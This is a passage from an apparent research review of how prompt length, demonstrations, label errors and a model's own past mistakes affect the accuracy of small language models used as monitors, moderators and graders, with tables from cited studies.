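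The broadest of these studies, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), tested 18 models. Chroma had a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that shortens prompts by picking out relevant text, but it also published its code. It hid a sentence in a long text and asked the models a question about it. All the models became less reliable as the text grew, and they declined faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less in common. Adding one sentence that almost answered the question lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

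Models also did better when Chroma's researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. This result is harder to explain by dilution, because the number of tokens stayed the same. The order of the filler evidently matters as well as its length.

Models also do worse with long prompts partly because they sometimes don't commit to an answer. Chroma asked 306 questions about users' chat histories, and every model did much better with the relevant 300 tokens than with the full 113,000. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often replied that they couldn't tell. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four leading open models gave up or offered an uncertain answer more often as their context grew.

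A monitor usually has to choose from a few fixed verdicts rather than write an answer. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested this kind of choice and found that three models still became less accurate as their inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the input. Chroma found no notable effect of position in its hidden-sentence test, so that weakness probably depends on the task.

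### Finding a fact and judging a text

Needle-in-a-haystack tests, which ask a model to find a fact planted in a long text, are a poor guide to how well it will monitor. Developers often use tests like these, similar to Chroma's simplest one, to demonstrate a long context window, and many models score close to 100%. The question usually shares words with the planted fact, which gives the fact a large advantage in attention scores. A monitor doesn't know in advance how a harmful action will be worded. It may also have to connect several steps that each look harmless, such as an agent reading a customer list and, an hour later, uploading a file.

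RULER, a widely used set of 13 tests, includes planted facts as well as harder tasks. *Double-P* (2026) gives the scores of two models with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Model | 16K tokens | 32K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted fact | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find one fact among many similar ones | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
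| | Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| Name the most frequent words | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 50.4% | 9.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 80.7% | 68.2% |

Scores on the simplest test do not decline. On the harder tests, Llama can still find the right entry among similar ones but can no longer work out what the text contains as a whole, while Qwen3 has more trouble with the similar entries. Llama still averaged 85% over all 13 tests at 64K, even though it failed one of them almost completely.

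Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, found the same mismatch in a much larger comparison. They tested 26 models on basic skills, such as retrieving facts, and on applied tasks, such as answering questions about code. At lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, the basic scores accounted for only 61% of the variation in the applied ones. GPT-5.2 came third on the basic skills and twelfth on the applied tasks. A model's rank at retrieving facts was almost unrelated to its rank at understanding code (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). A retrieval score may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a model to monitor a coding agent.

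### Do small models lose more?

The best same-family evidence comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which gives RULER scores for five sizes of Qwen3, with step-by-step reasoning switched off:

| Qwen3 model | 4K tokens | 128K tokens | Points lost | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 95.1% | 66.0% | 29.1 | 6.9 times |
| 8B | 96.3% | 77.4% | 18.9 | 6.1 times |
| 14B | 98.0% | 85.1% | 12.9 | 7.5 times |
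| 32B | 98.4% | 85.6% | 12.8 | 9.0 times |
| 235B | 97.7% | 90.6% | 7.1 | 4.1 times |

The smaller models clearly lose more percentage points. This pattern disappears among the four smaller models when losses are measured relative to errors on short prompts, because the 32B model made so few of those errors. Percentage points matter more for a monitor because they translate directly into missed cases. The 1.7B model is weaker still, scoring 81% at 16K tokens and 11% at 128K in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

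These lengths are demanding for small Qwen3 models, which need a special extension method to read more than about 32,000 tokens. Within that limit, their performance can be steady. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 94.8% to 91.0% between 4K and 32K. Over the same range, Velvet-14B, an Italian model with almost twice as many parameters, fell from 85.5% to zero, although its stated window is 128K. Further training can also offset some of the disadvantage of being small. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning*, it raised the 1.7B model's score at 128K from 11% to 44.5%.

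Other families show no consistent advantage for larger models. The original *RULER* (2024) paper compared two sizes of Llama on answering questions. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) did the same for GPT-4.1 and its cheaper mini version at much shorter lengths, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put questions to models after long earlier conversations, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked about long documents:

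| Smaller and larger model | Change in length | Smaller model's loss | Larger model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 4K to 128K | 15.3 points | 29.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | 256 to 2,048 tokens | 24.5 points | 27.0 points |
| Claude Haiku and Sonnet | no conversation to a long one | 3.5% | 7% |
| GLM 4.5 Air and GLM 4.5 | 32K to 128K | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

The larger model lost more accuracy in three of the four pairs. Haiku's result is less impressive than it looks because Haiku was the least accurate of the six models in its study and so had less accuracy to lose.

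All these comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether attention itself spreads out more in small models. Gollapudi and colleagues come closest to testing that. They repeated their experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, which collapsed at smaller collections than the 0.6B model did. But the models came from different families, and two are too few to establish a trend.

### Are newer models closing the gap?

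The strongest models improved quickly in early 2026. Huang and colleagues gave each model one score out of 100 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million:

| Model | Up to 128K | Up to 1M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.0 | 62.6 | 10.4 |
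| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 63.1 | 8.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the loss by more than half within a few model versions. Gemini 3 Flash held up slightly better than the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro, so this robustness is not limited to the most expensive tier. It is much less common among small open models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, had the lowest score up to 128K tokens, at 33.4, and scored 24.5 up to a million.

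## When do examples mislead a model, and are their errors copied?

A longer prompt can lower accuracy even when the added text is blank. Demonstrations also give the model evidence about the task, and it can infer the wrong thing from them. Wrong labels can mislead it, and correct examples can too, for reasons that depend on what the model learns from an example.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

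*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a task it already knows from training. A few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" are enough for the model to judge a new review from its general knowledge. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the examples. If a forum files refund complaints under "category 2", the model can't know that from general knowledge and has to infer it from the labelled posts.

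Pan and colleagues changed the labels in 16 classification datasets to separate recognising a task from learning it. In one version they assigned the usual labels at random, so the model could recognise the task but had no rule to learn. In another they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and removed the instructions, so the model had to learn the task from the pairings of inputs and numbers. The models had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters.

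With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points. With arbitrary labels, large models kept improving as they got more examples, while small models scored about the same. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones.

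Today's small models are not, in general, limited to recognising tasks. In the altered-arithmetic test, where recognising ordinary addition doesn't help, GPT-5-nano still learned a lot from its first eight examples. Some of the early peaks in the demonstration studies do fit a model that can only recognise tasks, because it would get most of the benefit from the first few examples, and any more would mainly add length.

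The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### How a correct example can suggest the wrong task

Researchers often describe task recognition as a form of Bayesian inference. The model starts with a probability for each task it might be facing and updates these probabilities with every example. If there are only two candidates, then after *k* examples

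odds of the wrong task = starting odds × *L*^*k*,

where *L* is the probability of a typical example under the wrong task divided by its probability under the right one.

Suppose an operator wants to sort forum posts by whether the writer admits to cheating, but the model considers it possible that it should sort them by whether the writer is angry. It gives the wrong task a 10% chance at first, which is odds of 1 to 9. The operator's examples all come from heated arguments, and such text is five times as likely in an exercise about anger as in one about cheating. The labels count against the wrong task, because they fit it only half as well as they fit the right one. Each example therefore multiplies the wrong task's odds by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5:

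| Correct examples | Odds of the wrong task | Probability of the wrong task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 3 | 1.74 | 63% |
| 5 | 10.9 | 92% |

Every label is correct, but after three examples the model is more likely than not to sort by anger, because the wording is stronger evidence than the labels. The operator could prevent this by choosing examples that distinguish the two tasks, such as furious posts from innocent players, labelled "fine". If the labels fitted sorting by anger only a tenth as well as they fitted the intended task, each example would halve the odds that the model sorts by anger.

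Real models make mistakes of this kind. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the colour of a banana. The model should have translated the second question, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. Lin and Lee also point to GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

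This pattern is known as early ascent, because the error rate rises with the first examples and falls later. The calculation above can't produce the fall, because after ten examples the wrong task would have a probability of 99.9%, and more examples of the same kind would only raise it. In Lin and Lee's mathematical model, each candidate is instead a group of similar tasks, and the examples shift the tasks within every group until they fit the labels. The choice between groups matters most when there are few examples, so a misleading group can outweigh the right one at first, but after many examples even the wrong group gives nearly the right answers. In one of their simulations, the misleading group kept gaining weight up to 32 examples, and the error began to fall only after that.

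Early ascent can explain a dip at a handful of examples, and Phi-4-mini's collapse and recovery in the inference study is consistent with it. But the theory predicts that a model should be improving by the time it has hundreds of examples, so it can't explain a decline at that point.

Accuracy can also dip and recover for a simpler reason. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested whether small models could tell if two sentences meant the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69% with no examples, 47% with one correct example and 65% with eight. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 68% to 34% with one example and recovered only to 43% with eight. But the 3B model also scored 34% with that one example's label reversed. About two thirds of the pairs in the dataset mean the same thing, so a model that called every pair different would score roughly 34%. The 3B model had probably settled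 on that answer instead of switching to another task.

### When correct examples compete

Extra examples can also hurt performance if they show only part of the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), using word puzzles in which symbols indicated what to do. In one puzzle, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the words". A question with both symbols required both steps, so "rich humble" became "proud poor". The prompts contained some examples of the combined task and a varying number of examples of each single step.

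The single-step examples unexpectedly lowered accuracy in most of the 12 open models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% as the examples of each step increased from 2 to 30. When Liu and colleagues added examples of only one of the two steps, the models they examined increasingly carried out that step and ignored the other.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models match a question to any example that looks similar, so they tend to follow the most common kind. In a prompt with five combined examples, increasing the examples of each of the two single steps from 2 to 30 lowers the share of combined examples from 5 in 9 to 5 in 65. Unlike early ascent, this effect gets stronger as the prompt grows. A moderation prompt could have the same weakness if it had dozens of examples for each separate rule but only a few in which two rules interact.

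In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that good examples can interfere with each other even when they all demonstrate the same task. They tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which is not a small model, on maths and common-sense questions. They called an example "positive" for a question if the model answered that question correctly when it saw only that example. On a set of school maths problems, the model's accuracy was about 83% with one positive example and about 60% with the usual eight examples. Adding more positive examples lowered accuracy.

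The way Chen and colleagues chose the examples probably explains much of this decline. Suppose a model gets a question right with 80% of all possible prompts. If we keep only the one-example prompts that worked, accuracy starts at 100%, and almost any change will bring it back towards 80%. As this explanation predicts, accuracy rose when they started with an example that had led to a wrong answer and added more like it. An operator couldn't copy the 83% method, since it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

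Their simplest comparison avoids this problem. A single randomly chosen example did nearly as well as the full set of seven or eight, with a loss of 0 to 7%. Most of the extra examples were redundant and wasted space, but this doesn't show that they did any harm.

### How much do wrong labels matter?

The best-known experiments on wrong labels date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that nobody would choose for a monitor now. Their results still shape what people expect of small models.

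In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each in two ways. When they gave the models 16 demonstrations with random labels in place of the originals, accuracy generally dropped by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs, the possible answers and the format looked like, which is close to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition. However, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

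Lin and Lee argue that random labels looked harmless because Min and colleagues used too few examples, at most 32. When Lin and Lee tested more examples on models from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, random labels did raise the error rate. The rise began with far fewer examples than it did with correct labels, so prompt length can't be the main reason for it.

Their experiment with GPT-4 shows how the effect of wrong examples can change as they accumulate. Each example gave two numbers and a total that was one too high, such as 73 and 80 making 154, with a question mark in place of the plus sign. Lin and Lee then compared GPT-4's answers with both ordinary addition and the altered rule:

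| Examples | Errors, judged by ordinary addition | Errors, judged by the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

Without examples, GPT-4 often asked what the question mark meant. One or two slightly wrong examples helped it recognise addition, and it usually gave the correct sum. With eight examples, it had learned the error. A few bad examples can therefore help a model that doesn't know what the task is, but more of them teach it the mistake.

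Consistent errors like these are more dangerous than random ones, because the model can learn a rule from them. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed the labels in the examples, so that "positive" became "negative", but still marked the model's answers against the true labels. Accuracy therefore stays the same if the model ignores the reversed labels, and falls below the 50% expected from guessing if it follows them. With all the labels reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Smaller models changed much less and often didn't fall below 50%.

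Wei and colleagues describe following reversed labels as an ability that emerges with size, but it didn't depend on parameter count alone. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50% accuracy, so they classed it as small. Training also mattered, since Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with reversed labels, while the versions with additional instruction training never did clearly worse than guessing.

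Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer an explanation for why a small model's limited capacity can protect it from wrong labels. They analysed very simple transformers that learn a rule from examples, and found that a small one uses only the most important features of the input, while a large one also uses minor features. Suppose ten features help to predict a label, the top two carry 90% of the useful information, and wrong labels add equal noise to all ten. A model limited to the top two gets 90% of the information but only a fifth of the noise. In part of this analysis, "size" means the rank of a matrix in a one-layer model, which is much simpler than a commercial language model, although Shi and colleagues report that tests on Llama models agreed with the theory.

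Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the copying inside the models by reading a prediction from each layer. In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar predictions. After a certain layer the predictions diverged, and accuracy with incorrect examples fell steadily, so the models apparently had better answers partway through and then overwrote them. Some attention heads in the late layers attended to the false labels in earlier examples and copied them. Removing these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

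### Reversed labels on newer small models

Krishna Kumar repeated the reversed-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including Google's Gemma 3 from 2025. Each model did eight tasks with up to eight examples. In tasks with three or four labels, Krishna Kumar rotated the labels instead of swapping them.

The paper concludes that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels, because an "override rate" was exactly zero in every test. But this measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one, and no answer can do that. Even a model that reversed every answer perfectly would score zero. The accuracy figures are more informative. Averaged over the eight tasks, they show how much each model lost when the labels in its eight examples were wrong:

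| Model | 8 correct examples | 8 reversed examples | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 66.9% | 51.5% | 15.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.5% | 67.4% | 12.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.4% | 59.6% | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.3% | 53.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 52.8% | 26.5 |

In both families, the largest model lost the most accuracy. Gemma 3 12B did better than the 4B model with correct examples and worse with reversed ones. This agrees with the older finding that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels, but it also shows that wrong labels can now mislead small models. On short film reviews, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training scored 37%, so it followed the reversed labels nearly two times out of three. Wei and colleagues had seen accuracy that low mainly in much larger models.

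The models' ranking by points lost changes from task to task. On hate-speech detection, the closest of the eight tasks to a monitor's work, Gemma 3 1B lost 37 points, the 12B model lost 32 and the 4B model lost 12. The 1B model's figure is a little misleading, because the model scored 36% with reversed examples and only 30% with none. It missed the improvement that correct examples would have brought, but the reversed ones didn't make it worse than having no examples.

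Scores also fell as the number of wrong examples rose. On the film reviews, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 87% with one reversed example, 69% with four and 47% with eight. An operator is unlikely to get every label wrong, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a few careless labels. The more realistic danger is a consistent mistake, for example if the person who wrote the examples misunderstood one of the rules.

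### A model's own earlier mistakes

An operator can check and correct the examples in a prompt, but the mistakes a model adds to its own context over a long session are harder to control. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied such mistakes with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed common words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first.

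All but the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model is right with probability *p* on every turn, it gets through *t* turns without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*, so a model that is right 99% of the time would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance within 15 turns.

The models' accuracy on individual turns also declined over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so one early mistake carried forward can't explain the decline by itself. The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it.

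To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote each model's past answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. As the share of wrong answers increased, accuracy fell further, although the length stayed about the same. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think the model's tendency to continue patterns in its context, which makes demonstrations work, also makes it continue a pattern of mistakes.

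Larger models handled length much better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that self-conditioning increases with size. Part of that increase may occur simply because a model that scores near 100% with a clean history can lose more accuracy than one that already scores low. Even so, these results give no sign that small models are especially prone to the effect.

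Reasoning made a much bigger difference than model size. When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. They may have learned this independence from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. Leaving their reasoning from earlier turns out of the context may also have helped.

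Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop its accuracy from falling as errors accumulated. Asking the models to check their earlier totals did not reliably help either. The Gemma models improved at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing because they sometimes made mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns did help, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next step. Earlier records are harder to discard when reviewing a day of an agent's work.

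Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in more realistic tasks. They read annotated records of failed attempts at three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop. These estimates depend on how they interpreted the annotations, such as remarks that an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. The records are weaker evidence than the experiment with rewritten answers, because an agent may repeat a bad search when it can't generate a better one.

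### Do small models copy errors more?

Direct tests mostly don't support the idea that small models are more prone to copying mistakes than large ones. In 2023 tests, larger models followed reversed labels more closely, and in Krishna Kumar's test, the largest Gemma 3 and Llama models lost the most performance on average. Larger size didn't protect models from self-conditioning either. The smallest model in Hu and colleagues' board-game experiment seems to be a counterexample, but it also had the weakest games to learn from, so its size may not explain the result.

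The reputation may come from the number of mistakes small models make. Suppose a small model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a large one gets 2% wrong. After 50 answers, the small model has about five mistakes in its context and the large one has about one. If each mistake raises the chance of another by one percentage point for the small model and two for the large one, the small model's error rate rises by five points and the large model's by two, even though the small model is half as sensitive to each mistake.

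This matters most for a monitor that judges many items in one long conversation, where it can still see its earlier verdicts. An operator can avoid that by starting a new context for each item, but the transcript under review will still contain any mistakes the agent made, and their effect on a monitor is less clear. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the mistakes were in the model's own previous answers, and its task was to continue the series. A monitor's task is to judge another system's mistakes, so it has less reason to continue the pattern.

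## Should a small monitor be given examples?

A few labelled examples usually help a small monitor or grader slightly, and adding dozens more rarely makes it much worse. But examples can also change how readily a monitor flags, and even a small increase can produce many false alarms when nearly everything the monitor reads is harmless. Operators can instead write the rules down or use the same labels to fine-tune the model.

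### What examples do for moderators and graders

*Seeing the Unseen* tested models on deciding whether a post advertises something illegal, which is close to a monitor's task. Most of the small models levelled off or kept improving with more examples, which is evidence against a general rule that examples hurt small models. But the examples needed labels, because removing them from a set of 32 examples raised Mistral 7B's false-positive rate from 8% to 42%, and the model did worse than with no examples.

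Graders seem to gain less from examples. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), going from 0 to 20 examples raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.487 to 0.515 and the much larger GPT-4o's from 0.483 to 0.523. *AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number of examples from 0 to 15 on five datasets and in most cases found little change beyond three to five.

Older results are similar. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used judges as weak as Gemma 7B and saw no significant overall improvement from six examples. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, found that with more examples, GPT-4o was more likely to give a maths answer the same score when grading it again, but only if each example came with an explanation of its score. The repeated scores could still be wrong.

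Extra examples made grading worse in one study. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, had Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score interviews with applicants to healthcare courses. With one weak, one middling and one strong example, agreement with human assessors on one question rose from 0.22 to 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell with four or five examples, and the models' scores were strongly biased towards the score of the last example.

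### Majority-label and recency bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) described this problem five years earlier in *Calibrate Before Use*. Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer most common among its examples, and recency bias is its tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues showed a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Changing only the order of four examples could raise the model's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

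The model's probabilities often still separated positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified too many reviews as positive at the usual 50% cut-off, but a 68% cut-off would have made it 94% accurate. To estimate the bias without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which should score 50%, and adjusted the model's probabilities until it did. With eight examples, this raised accuracy on six classification tasks by an average of 13.6 points for the 2.7B model and 5.9 points for the 175B model, so the biases probably reduced the smaller model's accuracy more.

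Newer small models still show recency bias. When *Seeing the Unseen* grouped the examples by label and put the illicit ones last, Mistral 7B produced many more false positives. Putting the benign ones last reduced false positives but risked missing illicit posts. Random shuffling largely avoids this bias if there are enough examples. The standard deviation of the F1 score across random orders was about 0.05 with 8 examples and less than 0.01 with 64.

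Examples can also make a judge stricter or more lenient without improving its judgement. *UDHRBench* (2026) gave several judges two examples of answers that respected human rights and two of answers that did not. Three leading commercial models barely changed. Fanar, a model built mainly for Arabic, improved substantially because it had been too lenient. The researchers concluded that the examples mostly shifted the threshold for an acceptable answer.

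### What mix of labels should the examples have?

Half the examples in a typical prompt are harmful, but in real traffic the share may be 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, a monitor should combine how common harm is with the evidence in the text:

log-odds of harm = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + ln(*L*),

where *p* is the share of cases that are harmful and *L* is how many times likelier the text is to come from a harmful case than from a harmless one. If half of all cases are harmful, the first term is 0. If 1 in 1,000 is, the term is ln(1/999), or −6.9. The same evidence then supports very different conclusions:

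| Strength of evidence (*L*) | Probability of harm if half of cases are harmful | Probability if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 91% |

If a monitor saw equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and assumed that harm was equally common in real transcripts, it would be 99% sure that certain transcripts were harmful when ten out of eleven of them were harmless.

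Real models don't follow the mix of examples this closely. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models ten examples for each of nine harm labels, plus ten safe posts. That made 90% of the examples harmful, compared with 2.7% of a random sample of posts. The two rates are 5.8 apart in log-odds, yet Google's Gemma 4 31B flagged only 7.1% of the random posts. In *Seeing the Unseen*, 64 evenly split examples raised Mistral's accuracy on all twelve kinds of illicit post but lowered it on benign posts from 87.9% to 84.3%. The mix alone doesn't predict the size of the shift, so an operator has to measure it.

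A balanced set of harmful and harmless examples is better than one that matches the real rate of harm. If harm occurs in 1 case in 1,000, a random set of 64 examples has a 94% chance of containing no harmful case. If the balanced set raises every score by about the same amount in log-odds, the order of the scores doesn't change, and the operator can correct for the shift by raising the threshold.

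This only works if the monitor gives a precise score rather than just a verdict. The odds at 99.9% are about ten times the odds at 99.0%, a difference that a monitor answering in whole percentages can barely express. The "N/A" correction doesn't solve the problem, because it is designed to produce even odds.

### Examples or written rules?

Majumdar and colleagues also tested the models with Bluesky's written policy, about 3,000 words long, in place of the examples. On the random posts, the two kinds of guidance led to similar F1 scores:

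| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The F1 scores don't show how differently Gemma behaved with the policy and with the examples. It missed a third of the harmful posts when given the policy and only 8% when given the examples, but the examples also led to a little over twice as many false alarms. That could be a good trade for a first-stage monitor whose flags go to a stronger model. However, the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so the gain in recall comes from about seven of them.

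These results don't settle whether examples help small models, since even Gemma 4 31B is above the usual size limit for a small model. The other open models, including Qwen's, did worse with examples than with the policy. Examples also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower, partly because many examples included images.

How an operator chooses examples can matter as much as how many they use. Majumdar and colleagues got their best results with the most typical posts for each label. When they picked the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged far too many posts, probably because each post appeared among dozens of similar harmful ones. Choosing by similarity did help in *Seeing the Unseen*, where the pool contained as many benign posts as illicit ones. In grading, *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) found that using similar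 essays as examples pulled scores towards the most recent scores shown, and that a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

A fixed set of examples is also cheaper. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that a provider can store its computations for a fixed set and reuse them for every item, but must process freshly chosen examples each time. As a compromise, they fixed 80 examples in a 100-example prompt and chose the other 20 by similarity to each item. On two Gemini models, this approach matched or beat the best alternative at as little as a tenth of the cost.

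Rules and examples can also work together. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked open models to sort texts by reading level. Without examples, deleting the written definition of each level lowered Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with the correct levels from 0.60 to 0.47. Across the models they tested, adding one example per level to the full instructions helped substantially, but further examples added little.

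Written rules also lengthen the prompt. Meta's moderation policy runs to 26,298 words, or roughly 35,000 tokens. Small models differ in how accurately they apply many rules. In *DynaGuard* (2025), Qwen3 was less accurate with policies of more than 40 rules than with a single rule. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained guard models for this task. It reports that its 8B model was still 88.4% accurate with 51 to 100 rules, and that its 4B model also remained accurate while its 0.6B model was less consistent. That test used different cases for short and long policies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

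### Examples or fine-tuning?

An operator with a few hundred labels can also use them to train the monitor. *Seeing the Unseen* compared the two uses on Mistral 7B, with LoRA, an inexpensive method that trains a small set of added weights, as the form of fine-tuning. The rows for LoRA show its best result at each size:

| Use of the labels | Number | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
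| In the prompt | 128 | 95.5% | 7.3% | 0.939 |
| In the prompt | 200 | 94.7% | 5.8% | 0.943 |
| Fine-tuning | 280 | 97.5% | 30.1% | 0.854 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,120 | 98.7% | 15.7% | 0.917 |
| Fine-tuning | 4,480 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 0.952 |

The researchers conclude that prompting needs 22 times fewer labelled examples than fine-tuning, but this overstates the saving. For each new post, they chose similar examples from the training set, so an operator using this method would still have to label the whole set. The monitor would also have to read 200 examples with every post, whereas a fine-tuned model reads only the post. However, fine-tuning on few labels produced a monitor that flagged far too many posts, though a higher threshold might have partly fixed this.

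With enough labels, few methods outperform fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends written policies for new or changing harms and for operators with too few samples, but considers a dedicated classifier worth training for complex risks. A fine-tuned model can be hard to adapt to a new policy, however. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.14 on Majumdar and colleagues' random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised the score to 0.24, still below the 0.44 of Llama 4 Scout, the larger general model from which Meta built it.

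### How an operator can test this

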